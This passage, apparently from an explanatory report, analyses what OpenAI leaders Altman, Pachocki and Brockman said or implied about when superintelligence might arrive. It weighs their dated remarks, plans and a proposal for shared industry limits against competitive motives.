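Altman had given his clearest date earlier, in September 2025, when he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no "extraordinarily capable models" that could do things people cannot, as Fortune (2025) reported. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because AI had long been able to do some things people can't. It also falls well short of his later definition of superintelligence, a system that would run a country or a major company better than any person could. A month after Altman's interview, Pachocki said superintelligence might be less than a decade away.

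Neither of them gave a date for superintelligence in the June plan, and Pachocki gave none in his September essay. They expected AI's own research to set the pace of progress in "the next few years". Combined with the March 2028 goal, this suggests that they thought superintelligence could come around the end of the decade, but it doesn't show how likely they thought that was. They never said how long the step from an automated researcher to a system that outperforms everyone at everything would take, and forecasters disagree about that more than about almost anything else.

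The November proposal is consistent with expecting superintelligence soon, because few people would negotiate limits on something they expected in 2050. But OpenAI also had competitive reasons to make it. Altman and Brockman wrote that the company had paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, at "a real competitive cost", and shared limits would slow its rivals too. If OpenAI's leaders meant what they wrote, they also had a new reason not to name a year, since superintelligence would now arrive only after companies had shown that they could control it.
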